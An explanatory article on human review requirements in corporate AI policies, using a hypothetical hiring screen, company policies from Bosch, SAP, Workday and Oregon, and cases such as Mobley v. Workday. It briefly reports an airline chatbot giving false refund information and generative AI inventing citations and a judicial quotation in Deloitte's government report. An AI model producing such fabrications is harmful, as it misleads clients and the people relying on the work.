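# Human review requirements in corporate AI policies and the limits of automated decisions

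## What does a company AI policy mean by human review?

A human review requirement is a rule that a person must examine an AI system's output about someone before the company acts on it, or afterwards if the affected person objects. Companies write such rules for software that ranks job applicants, rates workers, scores borrowers, sorts insurance claims or flags patients for treatment. The rule is often a single sentence in the company's AI policy, and in practice it may mean a recruiter who reads every application, an engineer who watches a dashboard, or a complaints address at the bottom of a rejection email. An applicant's chance of getting a wrong score corrected is very different in each case.

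### One application, from data to appeal

A hypothetical retailer wants to hire forty people for its customer service desk and receives a thousand applications. Each applicant uploads a CV and answers ten questions, and software the retailer bought turns these into a score from 0 to 100. The score is the *output*, meaning whatever the system gives the people who use it. Other products may output a rank, a label, a recommendation or a draft text.

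A score has no effect until somebody at the retailer decides what follows from it. That somebody sets *thresholds*: the scores at which the retailer accepts an application, rejects it or passes it to a person. Suppose everyone with 80 points or more gets an interview, everyone below 50 gets a rejection, and the files in between go to a recruiter together with the software's recommendation. If 100 applicants score 80 or more and 600 score below 50, the recruiter receives 300 files. For the other 700 people the output has settled the outcome, which makes these *automated decisions*. For the 300 in the middle the software provides *decision support*, because the recruiter weighs its output with other information before deciding. (The law has a narrower category, the *solely automated decision*, for a decision without meaningful human involvement.)

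One of the 600 is a woman who ran the front desk of a hotel for nine years. Her CV describes the work in hotel terms, which the software gives little weight, and she scores 46. She is rejected within minutes, without anyone at the retailer reading her application. The software also recommends against a man who scores 63, but the recruiter sees experience that the score doesn't reflect and departs from the software's output by inviting him, which is called an *override*.

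The recruiter's work on the 300 files is *human review*, in which a person who can change the outcome examines the software's output, either before it takes effect or on appeal. A clerk who checks that every rejection email carries the right name also looks at outputs, but this is not human review because the clerk cannot reverse a mistaken rejection.

Overrides can introduce errors as well as correct them, so describing them takes two rates. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The *wrongful override rate* is the share of right outputs that they change to wrong ones. Suppose 40 of the software's 300 recommendations are wrong. If the recruiter corrects 10 of them, her catch rate is 25%. If she also reverses 13 of the 260 right ones, her wrongful override rate is 5%, and the retailer ends up with 43 errors instead of 40. A low wrongful override rate can cancel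 the benefit of a much higher catch rate because right outputs usually outnumber wrong ones.

The last step is the appeal. If the hotel receptionist writes back and the retailer has an appeals procedure, a person opens her file and may put her through to an interview, though the forty posts may be filled by then.

### Where the person stands in the process

Companies use the phrase "human review" for at least four arrangements, and these differ in which errors a person has any chance of finding.

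Review of every case means that a recruiter opens all thousand files before the retailer replies to anyone. Only this arrangement can spare the receptionist her rejection. A company can easily appear to follow it without doing so. If a recruiter works down a ranked list and stops after the top 150, she makes each hiring decision herself, and the retailer can truthfully say so, but the other 850 applicants are rejected because of their rank alone.

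A company may instead have someone monitor the system, with the power to step in. An analyst at the retailer might notice that the rejection rate has jumped from 60% to 85% since the last software update, and switch the software off. Monitoring works for faults that show up in many cases at once, but it will not find the receptionist, whose score looks like any other 46. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes such tools for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The tools record what an agent does so that a person can intervene when an anomaly or policy breach appears.

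By checking a sample of decisions afterwards, the retailer can estimate how often its software makes mistakes. A recruiter might read 50 of the 600 rejected files each month. At most 50 applicants benefit directly, and only if the recruiter is allowed to reopen cases. In *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a form for agencies that want to use AI, the State of Oregon accepts that sampling may be enough for repetitive processes such as reading scanned text. However, a misread character is easier to correct than a lost job, and Oregon asks for more detailed review requirements for uses it flags as higher-risk.

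Review on appeal happens only if the applicant asks for it. Applicants who do not know that software scored them have no reason to ask. Errors in an applicant's favour never come up, because applicants do not appeal scores that are too high.

Only case-by-case review and appeal guarantee that someone who can change the outcome looks at a particular person's output. Monitoring and sampling are ways to supervise the system. A company can sensibly use all four, but if it promises applicants human review and only monitors a dashboard, they do not get the review they were promised.

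### "In the loop", "on the loop", "in command"

Policies often describe the person's position with one of three labels. In common usage, a human *in the loop* takes part in each decision, a human *on the loop* supervises while the system decides, and a human *in command* decides whether and how the organisation uses the system. Companies do not keep to this usage. Bosch's *In brief*, a summary of the German engineering group's code of ethics for AI, defines all three labels. So does SAP's *Global Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics Policy* (2022), the first version of the German software maker's rules, since replaced. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, uses two of the labels in its advice to customers.

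| Label | Bosch | SAP, 2022 version | Workday |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | People can directly influence or change the product's decisions | People can intervene in every decision cycle | AI proposes, people review and approve |
| On the loop | People set the parameters during design, the product decides, those affected can appeal | People can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation | Not used |
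| In command | The product is purely a tool, and people decide when and how to use its results | People oversee the system's overall activity and effects, and decide when, how and whether to use it | People make the final call, with AI as one input |

Workday's "in the loop" requires a person to approve each case, while Bosch and SAP require only that a person *can* intervene. A recruiter who has an edit button but never uses it therefore meets Bosch's and SAP's definitions but not Workday's.

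The meaning of "on the loop" varies even more. SAP used it to mean people monitoring the running system, and its definition did not mention appeals. Bosch provides for appeals but does not let anyone intervene while the product is deciding. Its example, reported by RCR Wireless in *Humans should be arbiters of AI decisions* (2020), is an emergency braking system, for which engineers define the parameters in advance and the driver has no say in the decision. Bosch's example of "in the loop" is parking assistance, where the driver can take over. The braking comparison is awkward for decisions about people because a rejection letter, unlike emergency braking, can wait a few days.

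Bosch and Workday apply "in command" to the individual result, while SAP applies it to the whole system, including the choice not to use the system. Workday uses the term only for decisions with material legal, financial, ethical or people impact, and adds that AI may screen job candidates but should not reject them on its own. The retailer's automatic rejection of everyone below 50 would go against that advice.

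### The six parts of a review clause

Since the labels settle so little, a usable clause has to spell out what they leave to the imagination. It has six parts.

The *trigger* determines which outputs a person must look at. It can be a type of outcome (all rejections), a band of scores, or a request from the person concerned. Taken literally, "AI outputs" would include every spelling suggestion in an email, so if the policy does not narrow the phrase, a busy department will.

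The policy needs to describe the *reviewer* more specifically than "a human". Otherwise, the retailer could give the job to an experienced recruiter, a new temporary worker, or the manager who chose the software and wants it to look good.

*Timing* separates review before the outcome from review after it. For the receptionist this is the difference between an interview and an apology.

The information a reviewer sees limits what she can notice. A recruiter who sees only a score of 46 can agree with it or guess. She also needs the application, the job requirements, and some explanation of what raised or lowered the score.

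*Power* covers what the reviewer may do and how much trouble it causes her. If she can confirm a score with one click but needs a manager's signature to override it, the company allows overrides but discourages them.

The *record* shows who reviewed what and when, what they decided, and why. Without one, the retailer cannot later show that a review took place or find out how often its recruiters disagree with the software.

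Measured against these six parts, a clause such as "a human will review AI outputs" settles nothing except the species of the reviewer. The retailer could replace it with this:

> Before the company rejects a job applicant scored by the screening software, a recruiter trained on that software reads the application. The recruiter sees the CV, the applicant's answers, the job requirements, the score, and the factors that raised or lowered it most. The recruiter may invite, reject or hold the applicant whatever the score, and needs no further approval to depart from it. The system stores the score, the recruiter's name, the date, the decision, and a reason in the recruiter's own words, even when the recruiter agrees with the software. A rejected applicant may ask within thirty days for a second review, in which a recruiter who has not handled the case makes a new decision.

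This clause is expensive because it requires the retailer to open 600 files that it now never opens. A retailer that does not want to pay for this should choose a narrower trigger and publish it. The clause also deliberately leaves invitations unreviewed, because everyone with 80 points or more will meet a person at the interview. The vague sentence hides both choices. A precise clause does not ensure that the recruiter reads carefully, but it gives the company and the applicant a standard for checking her work.

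### What published policies settle

Of the large companies that have published a promise of human review, Bosch makes the plainest. It writes that AI decisions that affect people "should not be made without a human arbiter". The German text, dated 19 February 2020 (Bosch 2020), uses *Kontrollinstanz* for "arbiter", which is closer to a supervising authority than to somebody who settles a case. It also covers AI that decides *about* people, a smaller set than decisions that affect them. Both versions use "should". Bosch does not appear to have published a successor, so this text, written before the spread of generative AI, still seems to be its public position.

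Bosch's summary therefore makes the trigger clear, at least in outline, but does not specify who the reviewer is, what information they receive or what record is kept. When the review happens and what the reviewer can do depend on which of its three approaches Bosch chooses for a product, and the summary gives no rule for choosing. In the on-the-loop approach, people check afterwards "whether the decision was carried out in the intended sense". That could mean checking whether the software applied its parameters correctly, which it did in the receptionist's case. Bosch does not say whether the reviewer may also conclude that the parameters were wrong for her and reverse the result.

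SAP (2026) put the current, third version of its AI policy into effect on 15 June 2026. The sixth of its ten principles is "Human Oversight and Determination". SAP commits to making reasonable efforts to ensure that the systems it delivers comply with these principles, but holds customers solely responsible for using those systems within their intended purpose and the law. A retailer that buys SAP software to screen job applicants therefore cannot rely on SAP's human review clause and has to write its own.

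The 2022 version of SAP's policy is detailed but leaves human review undefined. SAP required human oversight where a decision by its AI might directly affect people, but the form was to be settled "on a case-by-case basis". The options included in the loop, on the loop and in command, and others were possible. That is a defensible way to govern hundreds of different products, but a reader could not tell from the policy whether a person would see a given decision before it took effect. Philipp Herzig, SAP's chief technology officer, described the company's position more strictly in an interview with FutureCIO, saying that humans always have to be the last decision maker. His statement is hard to reconcile with the on-the-loop option in the 2022 policy.

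A second ambiguity is that large software companies also use "review" to mean the examination of a *product*. SAP's *Fairness, Transparency, and Human Involvement* explains that every AI use case goes through a separate ethics review. SAP has classed use cases as high-risk and sent them to a steering committee based on criteria that include personnel work and automated decision-making. Microsoft does something similar on a larger scale. Between July 2025 and June 2026, it supported more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features. Such a committee may well stop a bad hiring tool from reaching the market, but its members never see a job application. A company that cites these figures as evidence of human oversight is describing a different safeguard from the one the receptionist needs.

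Microsoft sets rules for its own teams in its Responsible AI Standard. It released version 2 to the public in June 2022 and presented human oversight as part of accountability, alongside impact assessments and data governance (Microsoft, 2022). Microsoft wrote in its 2026 report that it had since "re-engineered" the Standard, with core requirements for all systems and further requirements for particular scenarios, so the 2022 document is an earlier version of the rules.

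Thomson Reuters, the information and news company, makes a weaker commitment. Its *Data and AI ethics principles* states that the company "will strive to maintain meaningful human involvement". This promises an effort, without specifying what triggers a review or who conducts it. The company's internal practice goes further, requiring developers and product owners to describe their human oversight process in each model's documentation (Thomson Reuters, 2024). An auditor could compare that description with what people do, but the documentation doesn't record individual reviews.

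The State of Oregon has a form for officials to fill in, and it defines human review as complete once an accountable person has found the output "factually correct" and fit for its purpose, and is prepared to answer for it. The agency must specify what people have to review, who may do it and who gives final approval. For low-risk internal uses, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me", after verifying the items the form lists: names, dates, amounts, thresholds, citations and conclusions.

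| Part of the clause | Bosch, summary of the code | SAP, 2022 version (replaced) | State of Oregon, 2026 form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI decisions that affect people | Decisions by SAP's AI that may directly affect people | The agency specifies which outputs |
| Reviewer | Open, beyond "a human arbiter" | Open | The agency specifies who reviews and who approves |
| Timing | Varies with the approach | Decided case by case | Before distribution or decision |
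| Information | Open | A simple explanation of automated decisions, where practical; recipient open | Citations, traceable sources and explanations, as a mark of good design |
| Power | To change decisions in the loop; unclear on appeal | Varies with the mechanism; may include override | To approve release |
| Record | Open | Open in the passage on oversight | A log if the agency thinks it appropriate |

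Oregon's policy is weakest on how it documents review. In many cases an existing step, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, counts as proof of review. This spares officials a separate process, but the record can't show whether a review was careful or hasty. The test of whether output is "factually correct" also suits some tasks better than others. An official can use it to check a date in a summary, but it is poorly suited to a score of 46 that predicts how well someone would do in a job they have never had.

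### How many companies report such a policy

The broadest count is in *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of Thomson Reuters, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. It covers 2,972 companies in eleven sectors, of which 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. The other 87.6% said they had no such policy or did not specify. Broader statements of intent were much more common, with 43.7% communicating an AI strategy and 40% reporting oversight by the board or a committee. In its *AI Ethics Handbook*, SAP says it is among the 12.4%.

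Companies that report assessing the effects of their AI are more likely to report a human-oversight policy, though most still don't. Of the 836 companies that reported any kind of impact assessment, 28.7%, or about 240, also reported an oversight policy. Across the whole sample, 12.4%, or about 370 companies, reported one. That leaves about 130 with an oversight policy among the 2,136 companies that reported no assessment, or 6%. The gap may exist because companies that take one precaution are more likely to take another, or simply because companies that publish one document are more likely to publish another. The data cannot separate these explanations.

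The 87.6% figure is mainly a measure of public disclosure. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO collected annual reports, policy documents and web pages, and had a large language model use them to fill in a questionnaire for each company, with instructions to record an answer only where the text contained explicit evidence. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample by hand, and companies could correct and supplement their entries through a survey. A company with a strict but unpublished internal rule therefore counts among the 87.6% unless it reported the rule in the survey. Some companies do keep relevant rules internal. SAP's public policy, for example, refers staff to a development policy and a set of product standards that it marks as internal. In *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, Fowler (2026), who directs the Foundation's work on responsible business, similarly notes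 that most companies either have no policies to protect workers from the effects of AI or do not communicate them publicly.

The 12.4% may also overstate how common human review is, because the question asked about a policy that a human oversees AI *systems*, and a company can satisfy that with monitoring alone. The researchers did not choose companies at random. They favoured firms with a high market value and many employees, and gave more places to sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers, so the figure should not be applied to small employers. The report's numbers also need some care, because it mistakenly repeats 28.7% as the share of all companies that adhere to an AI governance framework, which it elsewhere puts at 13%. The 28.7% for oversight policies looks sound, since the report gives it with its own base of 836 companies and a matching remainder of 71.3%.

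Companies publicly disclose review on appeal even less often. Fowler reports that only 2% of the companies indicated that they had a complaints mechanism for workers harmed by AI. Many more will have a general complaints channel, but a worker who uses it has no assurance that the person who answers can see the software's output or change what was done because of it.

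## Why do companies want a person in the decision?

A company may put a person into a decision that software could make alone for any of six reasons: to correct errors, bring in facts the software lacks, limit legal liability, keep the trust of those affected, protect the company's reputation, or have someone who answers for the result. The reviewer's task depends on the reason. For example, a friendly recruiter who explains a rejection without the power to change it may reassure an applicant but will not correct any errors.

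### Correcting errors and adding facts

Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more of them than she introduces. Let *e* be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate. The condition is then

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

The hypothetical retailer's recruiter wrongly overrides 5% of the correct recommendations, or 13 of 260. The retailer therefore gains only if the recruiter also catches at least 14 of the 40 wrong ones, or 35%. More accurate software makes a gain harder to achieve. If only 6 of the 300 recommendations were wrong, the recruiter would override about 15 correct ones at the same 5% rate, and the retailer would be worse off even if the recruiter caught all six mistakes.

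This count treats all errors as equal, which the retailer may not want to do. A mistaken invitation wastes an hour of interviewing, while a mistaken rejection deprives an applicant of the job without the retailer ever finding out. A company that worries mainly about mistaken rejections can reasonably accept some extra invitations to avoid them, but it has to tell its reviewers so. The count also doesn't show whether reviewers achieve the necessary catch rates in practice.

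A reviewer can add facts that the software lacks, which is a different task from finding its mistakes. A score can be the best possible estimate from a CV and still be wrong about the applicant because the CV leaves something out. For example, the software may detect a two-year gap in an applicant's employment, while a recruiter who phones her learns that she was nursing her father. A recruiter who has the same CV and no time to phone can add only general knowledge, such as that hotel receptionists spend their days serving customers. This reason for human review therefore holds only if the reviewer has knowledge that the software did not use and is free to act on it. The knowledge must also be relevant to the job, and a recruiter's impression of an applicant's accent usually isn't.

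### Limiting liability

Managers may hope that involving a person will protect the company if its software does harm. Two North American cases are relevant to that hope.

The first case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36 and applied for a partial refund within days, which Air Canada refused.

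Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Rivers also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

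The ruling contains no finding on human review, and Rivers did not say what reasonable care would have involved. A company therefore cannot cite the case as proof that it must have people check a chatbot's answers, or that such checks would protect it. The chatbot also gave Moffatt information rather than making a decision about them. A person did look at the mistake, however. In February 2023, after Moffatt had sent a screenshot, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the company could update the chatbot. The refund dispute still continued. Review after the event could have kept Air Canada out of the tribunal only if the representative had been able and willing to return the money.

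In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment platform and was rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday argued that federal employment discrimination laws do not cover software vendors.

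Judge Rita Lin let the federal claims proceed on one of Mobley's theories, that Workday acted as an agent of employers. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she reasoned that these laws also cover an employer's agents, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday's tools. She found no basis in the statutes or case law for treating automated agents differently from human ones. Without this reading, she wrote, companies could escape liability for hiring decisions by saying they had handed them over to artificial intelligence.

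The human role came up directly a year later, when Mobley asked the court to notify other applicants over forty so that they could join the age claim. Workday appeared to argue that its system made no recommendations because it could not reject anyone without some participation by the employer. Lin replied in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that this would not defeat the claim even if it were true. Mobley's theory is that the software *participates* in the decision, and sending a recruiter a "low" match score could be enough. Applicants could also pursue the central question together, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the scores. Lin excluded people whom an employer had screened only by its own criteria, because Workday's software would then be no different from a spreadsheet.

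At this stage, the score remains part of the case even if a recruiter reviewed the application before it was rejected. Lin was deciding who should receive a notice, and she relied largely on Mobley's allegations to do so. She has not found that the software discriminates or that the recruiters' review was inadequate.

The case has moved slowly since. In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, describes that ruling as mostly procedural. In July she refused Workday permission to appeal immediately (Morse, 2026, *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit*). In September the applicants asked for class status on age, sex, disability and race. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to dissolve the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. If she agrees, its members could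 still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

Workday's defence now relies heavily on the role of the people who use its software. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that a court could judge its role only job by job, because recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 applicants at all. If Lin accepts the first argument, human involvement will make it harder for applicants to sue together, even if no recruiter ever corrected a score.

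This argument is little comfort to employers, since it moves responsibility from the vendor to them. Lin noted in 2024 that an employer cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating its hiring to a third party. An employer whose own recruiter confirms each rejection has an even weaker claim that somebody else decided. Review is more likely to limit the employer's liability if it prevents unlawful rejections, or at least leaves a record of lawful reasons for rejecting candidates. A recruiter who follows a biased ranking from top to bottom does neither. Data protection law adds duties that may apply even where nobody has suffered discrimination.

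### Keeping people's trust

Companies also promise human review because people dislike the idea of a machine deciding about them. The Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 American adults in December 2022 for *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023). It found that 71% opposed letting AI make a final hiring decision, while only 41% opposed letting it review job applications. Around the same time, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 4,000 adults in Britain for *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), and 59% said that clear procedures for appealing to a human would make them more comfortable with the technology.

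Both surveys suggest that people want a person to make the final decision, but they are weak evidence that human review makes a rejection easier to accept. The respondents were judging an idea, and most had not just been rejected themselves. Pew's 30-point gap may also have another cause, since reviewing applications comes before the final decision and may seem less important, whoever does it. The fieldwork took place in the weeks after ChatGPT's release, so opinions may have moved in either direction since.

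Human review can earn applicants' trust only if they know about it, but a company cannot promise a human check on its software without disclosing that it uses the software. Many applicants are now unaware that such software is used, which experts give as a possible reason for the small number of lawsuits, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. A company that says nothing may therefore be trusted more, for a while, than one that explains its safeguards.

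Applicants also have to believe the promise of human review, and they can judge it partly by when rejections arrive. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Workday said its tools are "designed with human oversight at their core". An applicant who is rejected in the middle of the night will wonder whether a person was involved. In 2024, Lin treated the night-time emails that Mobley described as a plausible sign of automation. A reason that refers to something in the application would be more convincing than a general assurance, and a recruiter can write one only if she has read the file.

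### Protecting the company's reputation

Mistakes with AI can embarrass a company even when they cost it little money, as Deloitte's Australian firm learned in 2025. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired the firm in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to examine an IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers on welfare. Deloitte's 237-page report appeared on the department's website in July 2025. It cited academic papers that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the errors and alerted the media (Newsday, 2025).

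Deloitte then corrected the report and disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI system, to help produce it. It repaid just over A$97,000, or 22% of the contract's value, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. In November, Fortune (2025) reported similar allegations about a Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

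City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* describes the work the department commissioned as an "independent assurance review", so careful checking was a large part of what the department was paying for. A client can expect a consultant who provides assurance to confirm that the cited papers exist and that a quotation from a judgment appears in the judgment. These checks require time and access to a library, but no specialist knowledge. When a journalist questioned the references, Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, emailed Deloitte to request "a response and assurance" by the end of the day. By then the report had been public for weeks. Any checks that Deloitte made before delivery and the department made before publication had missed the invented sources.

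Deloitte may be right that its findings stand despite the false footnotes, but the report still made headlines, because a reader who finds one invented source has reason to doubt the rest. To protect a company's reputation, a reviewer has to catch the errors that outsiders can check before the work is published, and these are not always the most harmful ones. Anyone with a search engine can expose a fake reference, but nobody outside the retailer can tell that the receptionist's 46 should have been a 70. A company that reviews AI output mainly to protect its reputation will tend to focus on published reports and neglect rejection letters, unless a lawsuit or a journalist exposes a pattern of rejections.

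### Someone to answer, or someone to blame

The last reason is that somebody should answer for a decision. Unlike software, a named recruiter can explain the decision to an angry applicant, apologise for it, or lose her job over it. This is useful to the applicant, but it also lets a company shift blame onto the recruiter.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, compared the human operator nearest to an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that when an automated system fails, the operator can take the blame despite having had only limited control over the system, while the reputations of the technology and the organisation behind it stay intact.

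One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had had little chance to practise because of automation. They reacted wrongly and the aircraft stalled. The pilots did make errors, and public accounts concentrated on them, but Elish argues that automation also shaped those errors by taking over most of the flying and then returning control at an especially difficult moment. She uses case studies to explain how blame can be misplaced, but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

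A recruiter can be in a milder version of the same position. Suppose the retailer shows her only the scores and recommendations for the 300 files and gives her four hours to finish, or 48 seconds per file. If the software is later found to have marked down older applicants, the retailer can produce 300 decisions with her name on them. The State of Oregon's test for officials, that they should be able to say "If this is wrong, it's on me", would be unfair to her, because she had no way to find out whether anything was wrong.

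A good reply to Elish is that removing the reviewer's name helps nobody. Without a named reviewer, the vendor can blame the employer, the employer can blame the software, and the applicant has nobody to write to. Air Canada came close to this when it argued, in effect, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A reviewer with real authority makes responsibility clearer because one person knows the case and can correct the decision.

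Whether she is that person or a crumple zone depends mostly on what the company gives her. She needs to see enough of the application to recognise a mistake and have enough time to look for one. Overriding the software must not count against her, for instance by making her miss a target for files per hour. Her responsibility also has to be limited to what she controls, such as how she reads an application. The managers who bought the software, set the thresholds and decided on her workload have to answer for those choices. She never sees the 600 applications that the retailer rejects automatically, so a company that names her as the human in those decisions is using her to deflect blame.

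Workday's argument that employers make the decisions resembles the pattern Elish described, but an employer that can switch the features on and off has far more control than a pilot in a stall or a recruiter with 48 seconds. The parties in *Mobley* dispute how much control employers had over the scores.

### The conflict with savings

Human review takes working time, and companies buy screening software largely to save it. Mobley's complaint quotes Workday's promise, on its website, to "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". In recruiting, dispositioning means deciding the outcome of an application, including rejecting it. Workday told the court in 2025 that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform since September 2020. Many of those rejections may have involved no AI, but having a person review each one for a minute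 would take about 18 million hours.

Reading the 600 rejected files at five minutes each would take a recruiter 50 hours, which is more than a week of work. The retailer sees this cost in the department's budget straight away, but it doesn't see most of the benefit, because it will never learn that the receptionist would have been good at the job. A manager under pressure to cut costs can therefore shorten the review a little every year without seeing any damage.

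That pressure weakens some of the six reasons more than others. A recruiter who clicks "confirm" every few seconds corrects hardly any errors and adds no facts. The company can still tell applicants that a person was involved, and it has someone to name if something goes wrong. It loses both advantages once an applicant, a journalist or a court asks what she read before she clicked.

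## What do automated decisions get wrong, and where do they beat people?

Paying a recruiter to read 600 applications that software rejected makes sense only if she can improve on the software's decisions. Software that scores people has several well-documented weaknesses, but in most studies that compared simple formulas with experts, the formulas predicted human behaviour at least as well. A weakness in the software therefore does not justify review on its own, because the reviewer may have the same weakness or a worse one.

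### What the data leave out

Developers usually build prediction software by collecting records of people whose outcomes they know and fitting a rule that links the records to the outcomes. They then apply the rule to new people. The rule goes wrong when a new case differs from the old ones in a way that matters.

The simplest problem is that the system lacks a relevant fact, as with the applicant whose CV showed a two-year gap but not that she had been nursing her father. Better software would not help, because it would still give identical scores to two people with identical CVs and answers.

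Conditions can also change after the developer has fitted the rule. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at the University of Michigan's hospital, which used software from Epic, a maker of health record systems, to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the spring of 2020, Covid-19 changed who came to the hospital and what a fever was likely to mean, and the software began to raise false alarms. The hospital's clinical AI committee switched it off. A nurse could have dismissed any single alarm, but stopping them all required authority over the whole system.

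Software can be wrong about rare cases with little effect on its average accuracy. Suppose the retailer's software learned from 20,000 former employees, ten of whom had been sign language interpreters. If its rule is wrong about all ten, its error rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points, which a developer would probably not notice. Ten people are also too few to show how well interpreters generally do at a service desk. The recruiter may never have hired an interpreter, but she can ask the applicant what the work involved.

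### When the target stands in for the real goal

Prediction software needs a target that somebody has measured. What an organisation wants to know is often hard to measure, so developers choose a close substitute from existing records. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed how much can depend on that choice.

The study covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients of a large American academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital used commercial software to find patients for a programme that gave people with complex health needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. It automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who received background information and considered whether to enrol them.

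The hospital wanted to know who needed the most care, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. Sick people generally use more care, but Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The paper discusses possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Lower spending produced lower scores, so at the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

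Two common safeguards would not have caught this error, which came from treating costs as a measure of need. The software did not use race as an input, and it passed a standard accuracy check because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

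They then trained three new versions of the software on the same kind of data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients that each version scored highest.

| Target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
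| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A manager could defend any of these targets. All three versions found expensive and ill patients reasonably well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first to the last.

The doctors' review did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who ended up in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment at the same rate within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%. The doctors had the patients' records and a say in who joined, but administrative rules also affected the result. The doctors probably had little chance of noticing the bias, because each considered one patient at a time and the pattern is visible only across many patients.

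Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the software's maker, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into a later version. The figures describe software from about a decade ago and do not show how the product works today.

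The same mechanism can affect hiring. If a retailer's software predicts which applicants will get good ratings from their managers, it will also reproduce the managers' prejudices. A recruiter who sees only the score cannot tell how much of it reflects the applicant's ability.

### Language models that assess people

Companies can now ask a large language model, software that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text, to rate a CV without training it on their own records. This makes scoring easy to set up, but a general-purpose model has not learned from data on the retailer's own employees, and its rating depends on the instructions it receives.

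A language model may also give different answers to the same request. Operators can reduce this by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word, but the answers can still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the calculations and therefore their rounding. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and so change the rest of the answer. After the researchers rewrote the relevant calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical.

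The experiment shows that an applicant's result could depend on how busy the server was, but it didn't involve job applicants, so it cannot show how often a hiring score would change. If the hotel receptionist's score moved between 46 and 51, the system would reject her on one run and send her file to the recruiter on another. The recruiter would not know, because she sees only one run. The retailer can cheaply measure how often scores change by scoring a few hundred applications several times each.

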